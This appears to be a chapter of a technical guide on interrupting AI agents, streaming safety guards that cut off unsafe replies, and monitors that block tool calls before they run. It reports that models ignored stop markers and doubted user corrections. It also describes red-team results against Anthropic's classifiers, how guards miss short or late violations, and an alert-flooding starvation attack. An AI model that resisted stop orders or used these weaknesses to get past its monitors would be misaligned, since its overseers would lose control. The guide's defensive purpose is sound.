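A stop order that goes through the model depends on how well the model handles interruptions, and there is little evidence about this. The most relevant study is *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The researchers had open models solve maths and programming problems and recorded the full working. They then cut it off at points from 10% to 90% of its length, inserted an interruption and let the model continue.

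In one test, models were interrupted with a marker that closed their reasoning section and required an answer. Answers were generally better when the interruption came later. But after early interruptions on hard problems, some answers were up to ten times their usual length because the models kept reasoning inside the answer. In programming tasks, they did this in code comments. The marker is only text in the context, so it can't force a model to stop reasoning.

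In another test, the interruption was a request to answer faster. Accuracy on harder problems fell by up to 30%, mostly because models abandoned their working almost immediately and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this "panic". A prompting method that keeps the working short didn't help, and on a set of competition maths problems it raised one model's panic rate from 3.8% to 13.1%.

In the test most like a typed stop order, Wu and colleagues inserted a correction to the problem. In one programming problem, the correction raised the lowest allowed score from 0 to 1. When the correction came late, accuracy fell by up to 60%. Some models doubted the corrections and continued with the original problem, even though they had been instructed to expect updates. With the cut at 30%, this self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors. Wu and colleagues then added a few sentences in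 the model's voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user. This removed the drop in accuracy on the two easier maths sets and reduced it on the harder maths and programming problems.

A model that doubts a corrected number might also doubt an order to abandon a half-finished task. But the 60% figure isn't an estimate of how often agents ignore stop orders, because the models had no tools and weren't told to stop, and dropping a task is much easier than reworking a maths problem. Wu and colleagues also couldn't interrupt commercial models this way because the companies' interfaces don't allow it. The results are a good reason to test typed orders on the actual assistant, and an even stronger reason to have a stop that doesn't depend on the model.

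### Calculating the longest delay

Engineers who build real-time systems, in which a late response counts as a failure, have a formula for the longest time a signal can take when every signal has a fixed priority:

R = C + B + Σⱼ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ × Cⱼ

- R is the longest time from the signal's arrival to the end of its handler.
- C is the time the handler needs when nothing interrupts it.
- B is the longest time the handler may have to wait for work that cannot be interrupted.
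- j stands for each higher-priority signal in turn, and Σⱼ means adding up the terms for all of them.
- Tⱼ is the shortest time between two arrivals of signal j.
- Cⱼ is the time that the handler for signal j needs.
- ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number, so ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ is the largest number of times that signal j can interrupt.

The formula assumes that one processor runs all the handlers, and that a signal doesn't arrive again before its own handler has finished.

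Nothing outranks the stop signal, so the sum is zero and R = C + B. If the harness reads a flag between calls, C is almost zero and B is 12 seconds, which gives the 60 deletions. For the kill, B is zero and C is 0.2 seconds. A faster handler would barely shorten the flag's response time, because nearly all of the delay comes from B. The owner could instead limit each call to ten mails, which reduces B to 2 seconds and the worst case to ten deletions, even if the tool doesn't support cancellation.

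The formula isn't useful if B has no limit. By default, OpenClaw holds a steering message until the current tool finishes, so a builder who wants to guarantee a maximum delay has to set a time limit on every tool call.

The sum matters for lower-ranked signals, such as the alert that makes the assistant ask the bank to recall a fraudulent payment. Suppose sending the recall takes 2 seconds, and it may have to wait 3 seconds for a bank request already in progress. An alarm about personal data ranks higher, takes 4 seconds to quarantine a message and can arrive every 8 seconds. Since R is on both sides of the formula, the owner starts with C + B and recalculates until the result stops changing:

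1. C + B = 5
2. 5 + ⌈5/8⌉ × 4 = 9
3. 5 + ⌈9/8⌉ × 4 = 13
4. 5 + ⌈13/8⌉ × 4 = 13

The recall can take up to 13 seconds. If the alarms can arrive every 5 seconds, the recall can take up to 25. If they arrive every 4 seconds, handling them uses all the available time and the recall may never go out. Engineers call this starvation. A fraudster could try to cause it by sending a stream of emails that ask for employees' home addresses.

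The best defence is to keep high-priority handlers short. The alarm's handler could block the message in a tenth of a second and leave the quarantine work to run later at a lower priority. The recall would then take at most 5.2 seconds, even with an alarm every 4 seconds. The harness can also combine repeated alarms into one, which sets a minimum for Tⱼ whatever an attacker sends.

### Masks and overlapping signals

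A stop at the wrong moment can do damage. When the assistant pays a €3,000 invoice, the harness sends the transfer and then adds the amount to the supplier's daily total. If a stop came between those two steps, the recorded total would be €3,000 too low, and after a restart the harness might allow a payment that takes the actual total over the cap.

The harness could mask the stop signal until it has completed both steps, which increases B. It could also add the amount to the total before sending the money. An interruption between the steps would then leave the total too high, which might block a legitimate payment but would never allow a forbidden one. Recording the amount first is usually better because it also works when someone kills the process, which no mask inside the harness can prevent. If a mask is unavoidable, it must have a time limit that the model cannot set.

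When two signals arrive together, the harness handles the one with higher priority and stores the other. A flag is enough to store a stop signal, since pressing the stop button ten times means the same as pressing it once. Fraud alerts need a queue, because each suspicious payment requires its own recall.

A signal can also arrive while the handler for another is running. Suppose the owner presses stop while the fraud handler is preparing a recall. If the harness halted the assistant and then resumed the interrupted handler, as a processor does, it would still send the recall, even though the owner ranked the stop above it. Every handler must therefore check the stop flag again immediately before it acts.

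### Priority inversion on Mars

A high-priority task may have to wait for a low-priority one if both need the same resource. Programs protect shared data with a lock, which only one task can hold at a time. Marwedel (2010) explains in his lecture slides that with two tasks, the high-priority task waits no longer than the low-priority task uses the lock. If a third task of middle priority pre-empts the low-priority one, the wait can be much longer. This is called priority inversion, because the middle-priority task is in effect holding up the high-priority one.

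It happened on Mars in 1997, to NASA's Pathfinder lander. Reeves (1997), in *What really happened on Mars?*, describes the fault as the leader of the lander's software team. The computer ran a cycle eight times a second. In each cycle, a high-priority task distributed data from the instruments, and a scheduling task with an even higher priority then checked that the distribution had finished. The failure went as follows:

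1. A low-priority weather task took a lock in the software that passes messages between tasks.
2. Medium-priority tasks pre-empted the weather task before it had released the lock.
3. The distribution task needed the same lock and had to wait.
4. The medium-priority tasks kept running, so the weather task couldn't release the lock.
5. The scheduling task found that the distribution hadn't finished, and reset the computer.

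Each reset postponed the rest of that day's activities to the next day. Marwedel quotes an account in which the resets also lost data, but Reeves, who was in a better position to know, writes that data already collected survived.

His team ran the same activities in the laboratory and reproduced the fault in less than 18 hours. They fixed it by switching on priority inheritance, under which a task that holds a lock temporarily takes the priority of the highest-priority task waiting for that lock. The weather task could then run ahead of the medium-priority tasks and release the lock. Lui Sha, Raj Rajkumar and John Lehoczky had published on this method in 1990.

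The operating system's supplier had left priority inheritance off to improve performance. The setting Reeves's team changed affected every lock of that kind on the spacecraft, so they tested extensively before sending the new software. They had seen the fault before landing but couldn't reproduce it, and their prelaunch tests hadn't covered data rates as high as those on Mars.

The same thing could happen to the office assistant if the stop handler wrote to a database before halting anything. A low-priority archiving job might hold the lock on that database, while a batch of invoice-reading jobs kept the archiving job from running. The stop would then have to wait for the invoices. Priority inheritance would shorten the wait, but halting the assistant before writing to the database is simpler.

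### Watchdogs

A component that has crashed or is waiting for a lock can't raise an alarm. A watchdog covers this case by acting when an expected signal fails to arrive. For example, Pathfinder's scheduling task reset the computer when the distribution task missed its deadline, whatever the cause.

Anthropic's kit has two watchdogs that are on by default. One aborts a request if the model's reply stops arriving for five minutes, and the other aborts a subordinate agent after ten minutes without activity. These limits are sensible for a broken connection, but they would not stop the invoices from disappearing, because an agent that makes steady progress on the wrong task keeps resetting the timer.

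A broken connection can block an order to stop, so the owner can have the harness run only while it receives a regular "continue" signal from a monitor that the model can't influence. The assistant then halts if the monitor crashes, the connection fails or a person withdraws permission.

The disadvantage is false stops. If the monitor sends a signal every 5 seconds and 1% of the signals get lost, halting after one missed signal would cause more than 170 false stops a day. Halting after three missed signals in a row would cause about one every two months, if the losses are independent. It would also extend the longest delay from 5 seconds to 15, enough time for 75 deletions instead of 25. Real connections tend to lose several signals in a row, so the owner should measure the losses before choosing how many missed signals trigger a halt.

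### What the law and emergency-stop standards require

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to intervene in its operation or interrupt it. They must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act probably doesn't class the office assistant as high-risk, though it might if the assistant also screened job applicants.

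The provision sets no maximum delay and doesn't require the stop to outrank other functions or to work without the model's cooperation. A queued message fits its wording poorly, since the model may read the message and carry on, but the provision doesn't expressly rule one out. In its non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), interprets the provision as requiring a way to deactivate the system, an associated procedure, or both, and suggests no time limit.

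ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops on machines, is much more specific. It requires the stop to be available at all times, to work with a single human action and to "override all other functions and operations" in every mode. The stop must stay in force until a person resets it, and until then no start command may restart anything it stopped. The reset itself must not restart the machine. The standard doesn't cover software agents, but the owner can easily turn these requirements into tests. For example, he can press stop, send the assistant a new task and check that the assistant doesn't start it.

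The standard's one exception to the stop's priority is that the stop must not impair other protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. By analogy, a stop should halt the assistant but leave the fraud monitor running. It might also let a recall go out if a separate program sent it without the assistant's involvement.

ISO also requires that the stop be designed so nobody has to consider the consequences before pressing the button. An owner who worries that a stop will leave the payment records wrong may hesitate while the invoices disappear. This is another reason to record each payment before sending it.

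iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the standard's previous edition, lists two categories of stop. A category 0 stop removes power immediately, while a category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power. For the assistant, a category 0 stop would kill the process immediately, and a category 1 stop would cancel the current call, wait up to 2 seconds and then kill the process. If the tool ignored the cancellation, the controlled stop would allow 11 more deletions and the immediate kill only one. The immediate kill is therefore better for deleting mail, where a half-finished job does less harm than a finished one. The controlled stop is better when the assistant is updating the company's accounts, because 2 seconds may be enough to complete an entry.

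## Stopping text while it is being generated

A stop button only works if somebody is watching, and few people read as fast as a model writes. Suppose the owner of the office assistant lets suppliers chat with it on the company's website. A supplier asks who placed an order, and the assistant starts to type the employee's name and home address. The harness could check a whole email before sending it, but in a chat window the supplier normally sees each word as the model produces it. The owner can add a streaming guard, a classifier that judges text while the model is generating it and can stop the generation partway.

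### What a guard reads and what it can do

A streaming guard adds a few steps to the ordinary loop in which a model generates one token after another:

1. The model generates a token, and the harness adds it to the reply.
2. At certain points, the harness gives the guard the reply so far, usually together with the user's request.
3. The guard returns a score for how likely the reply is to break a rule.
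4. If the score reaches a threshold, the harness stops asking the model for tokens. Otherwise the loop continues.

Most guards are separate, smaller language models that read the text. Others read the main model's activations, which are the numbers it computes for each token to predict the next one. Reading activations takes very little extra compute because the main model has already computed them. But only whoever runs the model can access them, so an owner who rents a model over the internet will usually have to use a guard that reads text. A guard trained on one model's activations also needs retraining when the company switches to another model.

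Once the guard has flagged a reply, the harness can halt it, replace the rest with a fixed message such as "I can't share that", or steer the model by deleting the recent text and having it try again. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested steering in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, using their own guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, and a method called CARE. The system kept a buffer of 40 tokens. When the guard flagged something, CARE rolled the text back, had the model reflect on the problem and let it try again, up to five times.

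They tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small model, with about 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. One automated judge rated 47.5% of the replies safe without steering and 85.7% with it. A second judge gave 64.7% and 95.7%. Steering delayed replies by an average of 70 tokens, less than a second at 80 tokens a second. It can produce a safe, complete reply where a halt would have cut the reply off, but the first judge still rated one reply in seven unsafe. A designer who uses steering should therefore have the harness halt the reply if the last attempt fails.

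### How often to check

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, give a formal way to compare guards that check at different times. If the complete reply has T tokens, a schedule is a list of positions

γ₁ < γ₂ < … < γ_K ≤ T

at which the harness calls the guard. The harness has to choose each position using only the text generated so far. Three schedules cover most designs:

- Per token, the schedule is (1, 2, …, T), so the harness makes T calls.
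- Per response, the schedule is (T), so it makes one call, after the model has finished.
- Per sentence, each position is the first token after the previous check at which either a sentence or the whole reply ends.

At each position, the harness blocks the reply if

P(unsafe | request, reply so far) ≥ η

where η is the threshold.

In the home address example, when the reply reaches "She lives at 14", a guard that checks every token has to decide whether 14 is the start of an address or of "14 minutes from the office". A guard that waits for the end of the sentence can easily tell, but by then the model has written the whole address. A guard that waits for the end of the reply has the most context but the least opportunity to prevent anything, unless the harness has withheld the entire reply.

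More frequent checks, like extra layers, also raise the chance of a false alarm, because a single flag ends the reply. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless reply with 16 checks would have a 1.6% chance of being cut off, and one with 160 checks would have a 15% chance. The real increase is smaller because neighbouring checks cover nearly the same text, so their errors overlap. Even so, most guards that check every token require evidence from several tokens before stopping a reply.

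Yu and colleagues argue that guards which check every token are unstable and produce frequent false alarms, but their results support this only weakly. Across five test sets, SentGuard, which checks after each sentence, wrongly flagged an average of 7.4% of safe replies, compared with 9.3% for the largest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, which checks every token. On two of the five sets, the token guard wrongly flagged slightly fewer than SentGuard. The guards differed much more in how early they caught unsafe replies. By the end of the second sentence, SentGuard had flagged 90.5% of them and the token guard about 70%.

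SentGuard detects unsafe replies quickly largely because of how it was trained. Yu and colleagues first trained it on complete conversations, then on conversations cut off at the end of a sentence, often close to where the reply turned unsafe. On one test set, training on the partial conversations raised detection within two sentences from 61% to 89%. The size of the underlying model hardly mattered on the researchers' own test set, where versions with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters performed almost identically.

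SentGuard finds the ends of sentences by their punctuation. A long table or block of code might contain no sentence-ending punctuation, so a harness that calls the guard only at the end of each sentence wouldn't call it until the reply was complete. Builders need to prevent this delay, which they can do by running the guard at the end of each sentence or after 40 tokens, whichever comes first.

### The exposure window

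The exposure window is the text that the reader sees between the start of a violation and the moment the override acts. Suppose the model produces 80 tokens a second, the harness calls the guard every 40 tokens, and the guard takes 0.15 seconds to return a verdict. In the worst case, the violation starts just after a check, so the model produces 40 tokens before the next check and another 12 (0.15 × 80) while the guard runs. If the harness releases text immediately, the supplier sees up to 52 tokens. A home address is about 15 tokens long, so the guard would nearly always halt the reply after the supplier had read the address.

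If the harness instead holds each block of 40 tokens until the guard has approved it, the supplier sees none of the violation. The price is a delay of up to 0.65 seconds, made up of 0.5 seconds to generate the block and 0.15 to check it. With n tokens between checks, v tokens a second and a verdict time of L seconds, the two limits are

exposure if released at once ≤ n + vL

delay if held ≤ n/v + L

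The supplier notices the delay mainly at the start, because the model can generate the next block while the guard checks the last one. SentGuard works this way, holding each sentence in a buffer until the guard has checked it. Yu and colleagues estimated the added delay by simulating replies with an average of 160 tokens in 16 sentences and a guard that took 36 milliseconds per check. Pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds to a reply. Running the checks while the model generates adds only 36 milliseconds, for the final sentence, at any speed up to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model finishes a sentence before the guard has checked the previous one, and the added delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

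A single check at the end of the reply would also add only 36 milliseconds, but if the harness held the text until then, the reader would see a blank screen for two seconds at 80 tokens a second. With sentence checks, the first words appear after about 0.16 seconds. These figures are based on the guard's average time, and a busy guard will sometimes take longer. A harness that holds text then fails closed automatically, because nothing leaves the buffer without a verdict, but one that releases text at once needs a separate rule to stop the reply when the guard doesn't answer.

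Holding text prevents exposure only if the guard detects the violation at the first check that includes any of it. If the guard passes the block containing the street and flags only the next one, which contains the town, the supplier has already received the street. The 90.5% figure for SentGuard doesn't measure this, because Yu and colleagues counted sentences from the start of the reply, not from the start of the violation.

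### Judging the reply together with the request

The most thoroughly tested streaming guards are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which stop its Claude models from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples for them from a constitution, a written set of rules about what to allow and block. This is not the document of the same name that describes how Claude should behave. The classifiers are mainly meant to resist universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards for most questions in a field.

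The first version used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's reply. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to computing costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) identifies its main weakness as the second classifier having to judge the reply without the request. That classifier could therefore miss a violation that was recognisable only from the two together.

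Cunningham and colleagues replaced this arrangement with an exchange classifier. It reads the request alone first, then reads the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes, each time in the context of the whole conversation. It stores its calculations for text it has already read, so it doesn't repeat them for every batch. They found that their existing request classifier could do this job without special training. But it was larger than the old reply classifier, so the new arrangement needed 50% more computation than the old one.

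### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front. It reads every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier, which decides whether to refuse. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't affect the user, so the first stage can have a low threshold. In testing, it escalated about 10% of traffic.

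The small classifier uses about a third as much computation as the large one. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage therefore uses as much computation as 33 checks by the large classifier, and the second stage adds 10, for a total of 43 instead of 100. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, so any further saving had to come from reducing its computation. The two-stage system needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but a factor of three came from a newer model and more efficient software in the second stage.

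The second stage checks only what the first stage flags, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in Anthropic's internal collection, and used the second threshold to control refusals. In the office assistant, a simple pattern-matcher could similarly flag any reply containing a number next to a capitalised word, and a language model could then decide whether the flagged text was an address.

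### The linear probe

In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's activations. For token t, it computes

z_t = Wᵀψ_t + b

p_t = σ(z_t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

ψ_t is a list of activations from every layer of the model, W is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Training sets W and b. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds the products and b, and converts the total z_t into a probability. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

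A single odd word can produce a high score in a harmless reply, so Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the average over a sliding window of the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

They averaged scores over a window of 16 tokens. Suppose every token in a reply scores −4 (a probability of 2%), except for one stray word that scores +8 (99.97%). The average is then −3.25 (less than 4%), and the reply continues. If the reply turned harmful and every token from then on scored +8, the average would pass 50% at the sixth token. Smoothing therefore prevents most false alarms from single words, but it lets a harmful reply run slightly longer before it is stopped. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number instead of 16.

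Training the probe raised another difficulty. Each training example had one label for the entire exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Two replies might share a harmless first sentence, after which only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout that sentence, since half of the examples that begin with it have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by weighting each token's error by

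w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / (sum of the same term over all tokens)

with τ set to 1. A token with an average score of +4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as a token with −4. The probe can rate the harmless opening as harmless at almost no cost, even in an exchange that later becomes harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a heavy penalty, which is appropriate because in use one flag would end the reply. The probe let through the fewest attacks when they used both the smoothing and the weighting.

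The probe was almost as good as the larger classifier at catching recorded attacks, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. When the probe escalates an exchange, the final system calculates

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Their errors overlapped less than those of two text classifiers, probably because the probe has different information. This is a good reason to combine different kinds of guards.

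### What the attackers found

Anthropic paid people to attack each version of the system, a practice called red-teaming. They had to find one method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of the questions, it produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's, as measured by an automated score.

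| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Computation relative to older design | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system's main advantage is its low computational overhead, which Anthropic estimates would be about 1% for Claude Opus 4. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage. The system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, which would have ended in a refusal.

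Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop in refusals from the 0.38% it had published for the original classifiers. But the drop is only about a third when measured against Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of real traffic. Two of the intermediate designs also refused less traffic than the final one.

Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older one, which is moderate evidence of an improvement. Despite the large number of queries, there were so few vulnerabilities that chance could explain the difference between the older design and any one of the newer designs, and the counts can't establish which newer design is best. The tests also guarded different Claude models, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the payments before they tested the two-stage system.

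No one found a universal bypass of the final system, meaning one that works for all eight questions, in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Four such attacks had worked on the older design, and one, which took 100 hours to find, had worked on the exchange classifier. The paid testers found none for the two-stage system, but experts outside that programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The result for the final system means that a bypass is hard to find, but it doesn't rule one out, because the same kind of test had already missed bypasses once.

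### Guards with other designs

A small company can't attach a probe to Claude, but other developers have published guards that the company could run itself or copy. These guards differ in how they detect that a reply has gone wrong.

Qwen3Guard-Stream is a language model with an extra output that labels each token of the reply safe, controversial or unsafe. The owner chooses whether controversial text counts as unsafe. To avoid stray flags, the guard acts only when two tokens in a row count as unsafe. To find where each training reply became unsafe, Zhao and colleagues cut it off after each token and had several models continue it. They marked the first token at which at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe, provided that another model also judged the text up to that point unsafe. The second condition matters because a model can continue a harmless opening with unsafe text.

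HaloGuard 2.0, which Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe, has 0.8 billion parameters, while Qwen3Guard-Stream comes in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. HaloGuard also scores every token, and it stops a reply if

p_t ≥ 0.975, or both p_(t−1) and p_t ≥ 0.70

The first condition catches very short violations, and the second catches a reply that drifts gradually into harm. Once either is true, the verdict can't change back.

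NExT-Guard makes a streaming guard out of one that was built to judge complete replies. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, start from the idea that such a guard must build up its verdict as it reads, so its activations should contain signs of danger before the end. They use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that translates activations into a large number of features, of which only a few are active at once. For each feature j, they compare its average strength in unsafe and safe examples:

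s_j = (mean in unsafe − mean in safe) / (spread in unsafe + spread in safe)

The method keeps the features with the highest values, typically 32. During a reply, each token's risk score is the sum of these features' strengths, each multiplied by its s_j. The method needs no token-level labels, which are expensive and often subjective.

| Guard | Reads | Stops the reply when | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
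| SentGuard | Text, after each sentence | One score reaches the threshold | Flags 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences, and 7.4% of safe replies |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | Text, at every token | Two tokens in a row get a bad label | First flag is in the right sentence for about 86% of replies |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Text, at every token | One very high score or two fairly high ones | Misses 19.5% of unsafe replies, flags 14.3% of safe ones |
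| NExT-Guard | Another guard's activations as it reads the text | The weighted sum passes the threshold | Average F1 of 84.3 on three sets of replies |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | The main model's activations, then text | The combined score reaches the threshold | Flags 0.05% of real traffic |

This table can't be used to rank the systems. HaloGuard's 14.3% comes from test sets full of borderline replies, while Anthropic's 0.05% comes from ordinary traffic, where most replies are clear-cut.

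Average F1 scores can also mislead. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of violations that the guard catches) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Fang and colleagues measured an average of 84.3 for NExT-Guard and 77.0 for the best rival streaming guard. The lead comes from one test set, on which NExT-Guard scored 88.8 and the rival 63.7. NExT-Guard was slightly ahead on another test set and behind on the third.

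Lenin and colleagues report an average F1 of 83.6 for HaloGuard on six test sets, about the same as guards five to ten times its size that read the complete reply. They had used HaloGuard's mistakes on those sets to guide its second batch of training data. They kept the test replies out of the training data, but the score is probably higher than HaloGuard would achieve on new material.

Speed figures need similar care. On one processor, HaloGuard takes about 24 milliseconds to score one token for each of 64 conversations. Lenin and colleagues divide this by 64 and report 0.37 milliseconds per token, which is the right figure for estimating how many processors to buy. But the exposure window depends on the full 24 milliseconds, because each conversation waits that long for its verdict. The guard can give each conversation about 42 verdicts a second, so to keep up with a model that writes 80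 tokens a second, it would have to process at least two tokens from each conversation at a time.

### Guards that never read the answer

Lenin and colleagues found that the first version of HaloGuard was mostly judging the user's request. They tested it on 332 pairs of replies to the same request, in which one reply turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. It flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe reply, which a guard that judged the replies but made mistakes would sometimes have done. When it flagged a harmful reply, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began.

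The guard learned this shortcut from its training data. In that data, 98% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so the guard rarely had to detect a change partway through, and the request alone often predicted the label. A guard with this fault can score quite well on a test set in which dangerous requests usually get dangerous answers. But on the supplier's chat page, it would cut off the assistant for replying "I can't give out home addresses", because the question had mentioned a home address.

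Lenin and colleagues then trained a copy of the guard on about 106,000 new replies, in which every safe reply had an unsafe twin and about half of the unsafe ones began harmlessly. The twins were essential because without them the guard had started to treat whole topics as safe. In an earlier attempt, the team had relabelled 19,000 borderline replies as safe without adding unsafe twins, which halved the false alarms but made the guard catch 17 percentage points fewer violations.

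The retrained copy was better at noticing when a reply turned harmful but worse on the ordinary test sets, so the released guard averages its weights with those of the original. In an earlier round of the same work, the retrained copy alone detected 72.6% of the points where a reply turned harmful, while an equal average detected 47.6%. An owner who needs to cut off a reply at the right moment might prefer the retrained copy despite its lower F1.

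Fang and colleagues found a related problem in other guards. They compared where three guards intervened with where people had marked the first unsafe token in each of 300 replies. Two of the guards, Qwen3Guard-Stream and SCM-7B, tended to stop replies before anything unsafe had appeared. The researchers attribute this to training on token labels, which they think makes a guard react to isolated keywords. The shortcut that Lenin and colleagues found would produce the same pattern, and comparing stopping points can't distinguish the two causes.

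The overall distribution of NExT-Guard's stopping points closely matched that of the human marks. A guard could achieve this while stopping some replies too early and others too late, so the match is weaker evidence than a reply-by-reply comparison.

The finding also seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' report that Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag falls in the right sentence for about 86% of replies. Both could be true if many of the replies they tested were unsafe from the first sentence, because a guard that flagged the first few tokens based on the request alone would still have chosen the right sentence. When Zhao and colleagues added the model's written reasoning, where harm often emerges more gradually, the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in only about two thirds of cases.

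It is better to stop a reply before it gives out a home address than after, so stopping early isn't always a fault. But a guard that stops early because of the question will also stop replies that would have been safe, and only a test with matched pairs reveals this.

### Choosing a threshold

The threshold settles the trade-off between misses and false blocks, as it does for any fallible judge. For a streaming guard, the owner has to set it for whole replies and not for single checks, since one flag anywhere ends the reply. A practical way to do this is to start from the number of false stops that users will tolerate:

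1. Collect ordinary replies, for instance 10,000, and make sure that they are harmless.
2. Run the guard over each one exactly as it will run in use, with the same schedule and smoothing, and record the highest score it reaches.
3. To allow 0.1% false stops, set the threshold just above the eleventh-highest of these scores, so that only ten replies exceed it.
4. Run the guard on replies that do break the rule, and record how many it misses and how many tokens of the violation a reader would have seen.

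If the fourth step gives a bad result, a lower threshold will help somewhat, but the owner may need a better guard or a buffer. The threshold in this example depends on only ten replies, so the true rate of false stops could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

It will also change with the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a public collection, and three of their systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of Anthropic's real traffic. The owner should therefore repeat the measurement on the company's own chats after launch. Adjusting the threshold separately for each test set makes a guard look better than it is. Lenin and colleagues found that this would have added about three points to HaloGuard's average F1, but rejected the practice because there is no way to tell, in real use, which test set a request resembles.

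The replies in the fourth step should include matched pairs. For the supplier's chat page, the owner could write 50 questions about employees, each with one reply that gives an address and one that politely declines. Some of the forbidden replies should be very short, because a rule that requires a long run of high scores can't stop a reply containing only a street and a number. Test sets rarely expose this problem because most of their unsafe replies are long. The 17-language version of HaloGuard requires three high scores in a row, so it can't flag a violation of one or two tokens.

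The owner can also use two thresholds. At the lower one, the harness stops releasing text and has a slower, more accurate guard check it. At the higher one, the harness halts the reply immediately. After a false alarm at the lower threshold, the supplier waits briefly instead of losing the answer, so the owner can set that threshold low enough to catch an address as soon as the street name appears.

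## Blocking actions before they take effect

Unlike a chat reply, a tool call has no effect until the harness runs it, so a check can cover the whole action before any of it happens.

### One transfer, step by step

Solko-Breslin and colleagues describe the check as a cycle that a monitor repeats for every call. The monitor keeps a state s, which contains the facts that the rules depend on. When the agent requests a call t, the monitor works out the state that the call would produce,

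s′ = Δ(s, t)

and applies the rules to s′. The function Δ describes what each tool does to the state.

For the office assistant's €5,000 cap, the state is the set of counters for each recipient and day. When the assistant requests the second of the supplier's two €3,000 payments, the cycle runs as follows:

1. The harness intercepts the request, so nothing reaches the bank.
2. It copies the supplier's counter for today, which stands at €3,000, and adds €3,000 to the copy.
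3. It compares the result, €6,000, with the limit and finds that the transfer would break the rule.
4. It discards the copy, leaves the real counter at €3,000, and tells the model that this supplier can receive only €2,000 more today.

If the request had been for €2,000, the harness would have saved the new total of €5,000 and then sent the money.

Discarding the copy keeps refused requests from raising the counter. Otherwise, one absurd request for €1 million would block every payment to that supplier for the rest of the day. The harness also has to handle payments that fail after the commit. If the bank rejects a transfer because the account is closed, the harness should subtract the amount again. If the bank doesn't answer, the money may or may not have left, so the amount should stay in the counter until someone finds out whether it did.

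The cycle works only as well as Δ describes the tools. Δ is a single addition for a transfer, but nobody can write it down in advance for a command that runs an arbitrary program.

### Checking the call that will actually run

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies each rule to the concrete values in a tool call and passes an allowed call on unchanged. If a harness checks anything other than those values, or changes the call after approving it, the action it carries out may differ from the one it approved.

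*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning his son, when a new employee might also be called Bob. If the rule checks only the name and the payment tool looks up the account afterwards, the rule can approve a payment meant for the son and the tool can send it to the employee. The harness should look up the account number first, then check that number and pass it to the payment tool. Amounts need the same care. A request for 4,900 passes a check against a €5,000 limit, but if the tool then reads the figure as pounds, more than €5,000 leaves the account.

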